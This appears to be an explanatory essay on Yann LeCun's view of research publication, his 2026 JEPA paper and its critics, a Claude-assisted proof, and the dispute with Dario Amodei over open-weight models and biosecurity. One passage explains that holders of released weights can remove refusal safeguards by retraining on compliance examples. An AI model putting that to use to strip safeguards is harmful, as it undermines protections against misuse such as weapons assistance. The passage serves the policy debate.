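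In Daedalus, LeCun describes a spectrum from basic research to engineering, and says that at some point along it a company that wants to keep its competitive edge should stop publishing. He also accepts that governments and companies could raise the threshold for publishing research for reasons of safety or geopolitics, although this would slow them down. DeepMind's managers could defend most of their embargoes on these grounds. They would find it harder to defend withholding results that made Google's models look bad, because LeCun's main reason for publishing is to stop researchers from fooling themselves.

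LeCun has hardly changed his definition since 2024. He now summarises his public position as "If an advance is not published, it's not research, because you can fool yourself," with "research" in place of "science". He also says that if a team can solve a problem in secret, the problem was probably not that difficult. The history of public-key cryptography suggests otherwise. Clifford Cocks solved in secret a problem that his colleagues at GCHQ had failed to solve for several years.

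### LeCun's paper of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University posted a preprint that serves as a test case for LeCun's view of publication. Both list AMI Labs as an affiliation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) examines a 2024 conjecture that AI models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. A model represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. Two models agree "up to a rotation" if rotating one model's whole cloud of points can make it line up with the other's.

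The paper concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the design that LeCun prefers to language models. A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs and learns to give both members of a pair similar embeddings. In the simplest version, it minimises

the average of ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖² over all pairs (z, z′),

where h(z) is the embedding of a state of the world z. The model could cheat by giving every state the same embedding, so a further condition requires each of the embedding's k coordinates to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and to be uncorrelated with the others.

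The proof assumes that every image and every text fully determines the state of the world it describes, and that the image pairs and the text pairs link the same states. The image model and the text model are then solving the same problem in different notation. Balestriero and LeCun show that if there is a "spectral gap", this problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, so both models must arrive at it. Each model keeps the k patterns that are best preserved from one member of a pair to the other, and a spectral gap means that the kth pattern is strictly better preserved than the next one.

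This suggests training on two descriptions of the same scene instead of two damaged copies of one description. To test the idea, Balestriero and LeCun trained text models of the same size on the texts accompanying 940 million web images, changing only the training method. They then used 1,024 captioned images to compare each text model with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the text model, and measured the fraction that appeared in both lists. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

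| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of a scene | 109 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA trained on damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

With different descriptions, a JEPA scored 0.109 after training on 21.6 million samples. Next-token prediction, the usual training method for language models, scored about the same with 900 million, so the paper claims a 42-fold reduction in training samples.

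Cadot (2026) asks in the French technology site Numerama whether LeCun has found proof that size doesn't determine a language model's quality. The article, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an influencer as saying "Yann LeCun was right". The experiment can't show that size doesn't determine quality, because it measures agreement with image models and not the ability to reason or answer questions. Even the highest-scoring model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with the image model DINOv2.

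Balestriero and LeCun disclose several weaknesses. The score of 0.184 is an average of three runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored 0.121, and they chose the setting for the other three after seeing that result. The average of all four is 0.168, still higher than the language models' scores. Most of the descriptions came from an AI captioner trained on matched images and texts. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when they replaced its captions with paraphrases made from text alone. They also say that none of their experiments exactly meets the conditions of their main theorem.

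The experiments use a different condition to keep the embeddings apart, which pushes them towards a bell-shaped distribution. Balestriero and LeCun had only assumed that this condition leads to a single solution, and eleven days later *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) gave counterexamples. In one, the world has two scenes, each with two possible observations. A model that records only the scene produces two values, which fit a bell curve poorly, and its total loss is at least 0.418. Recording irrelevant details as well can bring the loss below 0.369, so every best solution includes them. Each best solution also has an equally good alternative that cannot be rotated into it.

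Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, also objected to the simpler version. If both members of a pair always show the same state, their embeddings match whatever the model does, so the loss is always zero. With three equally likely states and a single coordinate, the model could assign the states values proportional to 1, −1 and 0, or to 1, 1 and −2. Both are perfect solutions, but the first treats the first two states as opposites and the second treats them as identical. As Li acknowledges, the theorem also allows pairs of different but related states, and it can still hold for those. His criticism therefore applies mainly to the original paper's plain-language summary, which refers to two observations of one scene. He accepts the experiments as evidence that some training pairs work better than others.

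Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of those experiments by early December. Park (2026), in *플라토닉 표현 정리*, a summary on a Korean programming forum, notes that the authors released their training code and the settings for 345 runs. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, describes new evidence that language models resemble one another, but that is a different finding from LeCun's. So publication exposed flaws quickly, before any journal had reviewed the paper, but only in the mathematics, because Xu and Li could test a theorem by reasoning alone, while checking the 0.184 requires training a model on 900 million samples.

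### A proof from a proprietary model

Anthropic does not release the weights of its AI model, Claude, or fully explain how it trains the model, but outsiders have been able to check a proof found with it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used his own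 computer checks to confirm both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

Outsiders could check the result without knowing how Claude works because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. To judge a benchmark score, however, they need to know which model the company tested and how, as Llama 4 showed. How much a company has to disclose therefore depends on what it is claiming. Anthropic's secrecy is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it makes it harder to judge how much of the work Claude did. Outsiders have to rely largely on the account of Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

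The proof meets LeCun's definition of research because Alpöge released it in a form that others could check, even though the model that helped find it remains proprietary.

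## LeCun's case for open-weight models and its critics

LeCun wants companies to publish their research, and he wants many of them to give away their trained models too. He told a US Senate committee in September 2023 that he favoured the free exchange of "scientific publications, open source code, and trained models", according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. He wants papers shared because this helps scientists catch mistakes, but he wants model weights released mainly to stop a few companies from deciding what everyone else reads.

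### Assistants and newspapers

LeCun explained his case for open-weight models to TIME in January 2024. He expects people to replace search engines with AI assistants, which will then supply nearly all the information they see. Belshaw, in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, quotes him as saying, "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system." If a handful of American and Chinese companies build all the assistants, everyone will get those companies' biases, which LeCun considers dangerous for democracy and for smaller languages and cultures. He argues that people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers.

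Few countries or universities can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many can afford to train an existing one a little further on their own texts. To do this independently, they need the weights. LeCun compares a shared model to Wikipedia, which volunteers around the world wrote and which he thinks no American West Coast company could have produced. In 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he was promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for many groups to train a common model without pooling their data.

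Some companies let customers adapt a closed model through an online service, but those customers depend on the service. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, as Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. No government can block access to a model people have already downloaded, so the episode is good evidence for LeCun's worry about dependence.

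He also argues that openness makes AI safer. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he says that outsiders who have a model can test it for weaknesses and help fix them. He told TIME that sharing would speed up progress so much that "the bad guys always trail behind", and that good AI systems would defeat bad ones. But a released model reaches honest and dishonest users on the same day, so the honest ones can stay ahead only if they have more computing power or skill, or if some companies keep their best models closed.

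LeCun told the senators that there was a role for both proprietary and open models, but he has long suspected the motives of people who want restrictions. In a 2023 post that The Decoder covered in *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told researchers who warned of catastrophe that they were helping companies lobby for a ban on open research. He named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the lobbyists, according to the text preserved in a forum thread, *Regulate Us!*.

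### Papers without weights, and weights without papers

Someone could accept everything LeCun says about publication and still think that companies should keep their weights. A developer can disclose the method, the weights, both or neither:

| | Weights released | Weights withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Method published | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) |
| Method withheld | Grok-1 (xAI, 2024) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |

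The Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its language model OLMo with a paper, the code and the training data, so outsiders could run the model and repeat the work. DeepMind kept AlphaZero's weights but described the method well enough for volunteers to build their own version. xAI let anyone download Grok-1 but published no paper on how it trained the model and did not disclose the data. OpenAI withheld both the weights and the training method for GPT-4.

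Grok-1 is an open-weight model and AlphaZero is not, but only the work behind AlphaZero was science by LeCun's definition. Outsiders can use weights to see how a model behaves and to check some claims, such as Llama 4's leaderboard score. But they still need a paper to learn why one training method works better than another.

Meta's Llama models, which LeCun often cites, illustrate the difference. The paper on the first Llama, in February 2023, listed its sources of text and their proportions, and other developers used the list to assemble a similar dataset. Five months later, the paper on Llama 2 said only that the text came from publicly available sources. Its licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains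 the standard definition of open-source software, said that the licence did not qualify as open source.

Critics can therefore object that Llama fails LeCun's own test, since nobody can reproduce a model without knowing what data it was trained on. His defenders can reply that Meta's papers described the architecture and training in enough detail for other laboratories to test the findings on their own data, even though they could not rebuild Llama. They can add that a Senegalese university adapting a model to Wolof needs the weights and has little use for the original dataset. This reply supports LeCun's argument about languages and cultures, but it does not make Llama the open-source AI he often called it. The licence is also hard to reconcile with his fear of corporate control, because it let Meta decide which of its largest rivals could use the model.

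### What Meta and xAI have released

Meta meant the first Llama only for approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within days. LeCun says that Meta's leaders then debated every week whether to release Llama 2. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued strongly for it, until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Meta went on to release Llama 3 and Llama 4. It was giving away models close to the best available. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, its largest version matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached only 71 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

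Meta changed its policy with the Muse models, which followed Llama. It withheld the weights of the first, Muse Spark, at its launch in April 2026, though it said it hoped to release later versions. By June the French Tech Journal was writing that Meta had "clammed up". When his interviewer in Paris remarked that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch, LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch," a pun on the name of the free AI software that Meta's researchers created. In December Raschka's leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

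xAI has released less. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under a standard open-source licence, which was freer than Llama's. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, but by then it was already selling Grok 4, and the new licence forbade people to use the model to train others. Meta under LeCun was therefore more generous with its newest work, and it published far more about its methods. His praise in 2024 for Musk's position on open source was fair at the time, but since then both companies have kept their best models to themselves.

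### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the main case against releasing powerful models at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could supply some of these steps, but not reliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years unless developers took precautions.

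When the senators asked about open models, he explained why such precautions depend on keeping control of the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, change what it is willing to do, and cut off a user. Once the company releases the weights, "it's entirely out of your hands," he said, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it examples of refusals, and others can train it further on examples of compliance. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in the model cannot recall the copies.

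Amodei told the senators that small and medium-sized models were not seriously dangerous and that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". But he was worried about where the trend was heading, and he wanted the Senate to challenge supporters of openness to invent safeguards that users could not remove. The other two witnesses agreed with him. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton and described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, repeated Hinton's question of whether anyone would make nuclear bombs open source if they were software. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, compared a reckless developer to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and thought that the company should share the liability for a bomb made from it.

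In the statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei also argued that giving attackers and defenders the same model could help the attackers more. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case.

LeCun had answered an earlier version of this in the TIME interview. He cited a RAND Corporation study that found the language models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, because they only repeated what people could find online. But he added that "future systems are a different story". So in 2023 and early 2024, the two men largely agreed that existing open models posed little danger. They disagreed about what to do once models became more capable, which the RAND study could not settle.

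### The July 2026 letter and the evidence on misuse

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In response, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, also signed, but Anthropic did not. Willison counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

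The letter concedes Amodei's main point, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. It adds that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can be stolen and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everyone depends on a few of them, a single failure can do great damage.

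Amodei accepted much of this, including the benefits to competition and customers, but replied that openness might just as easily help attackers more than defenders. Both sides could be right about different dangers. Wide access to a good model may help defend widely used software, because a programmer who finds a flaw can fix it for everyone at once, but nobody can protect everyone from a new biological virus that way.

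Even in computer security the evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' hosted models. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

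This shows that criminals do use open models, which is evidence that the danger is real. But the agency did not say how many of the attacks relied on them, and criminals can also go through the resellers. Security specialists had built the hacking software to test their own systems. That fits both the letter's point that defenders need to practise with the same tools as attackers and Amodei's point that whoever releases a tool cannot choose who uses it.

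How much a company gains by withholding a model depends partly on how soon an open model catches up. Raschka measures this lag by finding the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high as a given open model on an index of general ability. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the gap, because companies can have stronger unreleased models.

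The gap is wider in computer security. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts a later version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. An American company that withholds a model can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, but it cannot keep the same abilities from attackers for long unless the Chinese laboratories withhold theirs too.

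The Chinese laboratories' lead has also weakened one of LeCun's arguments. In 2023 he told the senators that open American models would keep the United States ahead and ensure that the world's base models reflected American values. Three years later, the best open models came from China. This is less of a problem for his broader argument that models should come from many countries.

### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

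Anthropic says that it has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would achieve little, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asks for three other measures:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
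- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

Critics believe such rules could have much the same effect as a ban. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, supporters of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would end up restricting models that developers built independently. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of rules that entrench the largest companies. In June 2026 LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal."

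The effect of Amodei's proposal on open models would depend largely on how testers treated safeguards. If a closed model helps with biological weapons, its developer can add a filter on its servers and have the model retested, but an open model's developer cannot rely on a filter because users can run the model without it. Testers who judged open models with their safeguards removed would have to fail any that had dangerous knowledge, and the developer could release the model only after finding a way to remove that knowledge. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer. Unless such methods work, his proposal could amount to a ban on the most capable open models. It would not affect the great majority of open models, so LeCun exaggerates when he says that Anthropic wants to make open source illegal.

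### The printing press and "medieval obscurantism"

LeCun made that accusation at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he also compared AI to the printing press. He said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist printing, but it brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He considers language models another technology that spreads existing knowledge, and called anyone who blocks it out of fear "a medieval obscurantist". Kitson quotes him as allowing one limit: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

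LeCun's comparison with the Ottoman ban on printing is weaker than it sounds. Historians dispute whether the sultans ever banned printing. More importantly, an AI agent can break into a computer, whereas a book can only explain how. Language models can also produce new knowledge, as when Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison works best for ordinary uses of AI, such as answering questions and translating, which Amodei does not want to restrict.

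On 22 November 2026 LeCun repeated the charge on X, in reply to a post with a video of Amodei's testimony. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into the risks of AI, "basically owns Anthropic", and called it "a messianic cult". 观察者网 noted in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that the video, which had drawn new attention, was more than three years old.

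GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. According to the Chinese report, researchers at Cornell University later rated the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. A half-sized version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so holding back the full model had offered little protection. LeCun has a point that OpenAI's warning was exaggerated. But OpenAI released the full model within nine months, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to outlaw open models. And being wrong about fake news in 2019 does not show that Amodei was wrong about biology in 2023.

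### Who gains from each position

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from strict rules because it sells access to Claude and loses a customer whenever a business switches to a free model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, and that investors fear for the profits of the closed laboratories. Anthropic sold shares to the public three days before LeCun's post. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The tests he wants would also apply to Claude, though a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

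LeCun also had his employer's interests to defend when he told the Senate in 2023 that open models make AI safer. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away, while the free model put pressure on rivals that charged for theirs. Meta also hoped that outside developers would adopt Llama as a standard. After spending heavily to catch up with those rivals, it kept its new model closed because openness no longer suited its business.

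AMI Labs gives LeCun a different interest. The company is building world models as an alternative to language models, so it gains if investors decide that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking the wrong approach, and it might one day have to pay for the tests that Amodei proposes. But LeCun campaigned for open models years before he founded AMI Labs. He pressed for the release of Llama 2 when Meta's leaders were still undecided, so he was not simply repeating Meta's policy.

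Many of the letter's signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. OpenAI signed the letter within days of its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

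People with less to gain also disagree with each other about open-weight models. Bengio told the Senate that releasing dangerous software makes it available to "all the bad actors". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that he was "very worried" about losing access to the Chinese models, because researchers can study and modify them in ways closed models do not allow.
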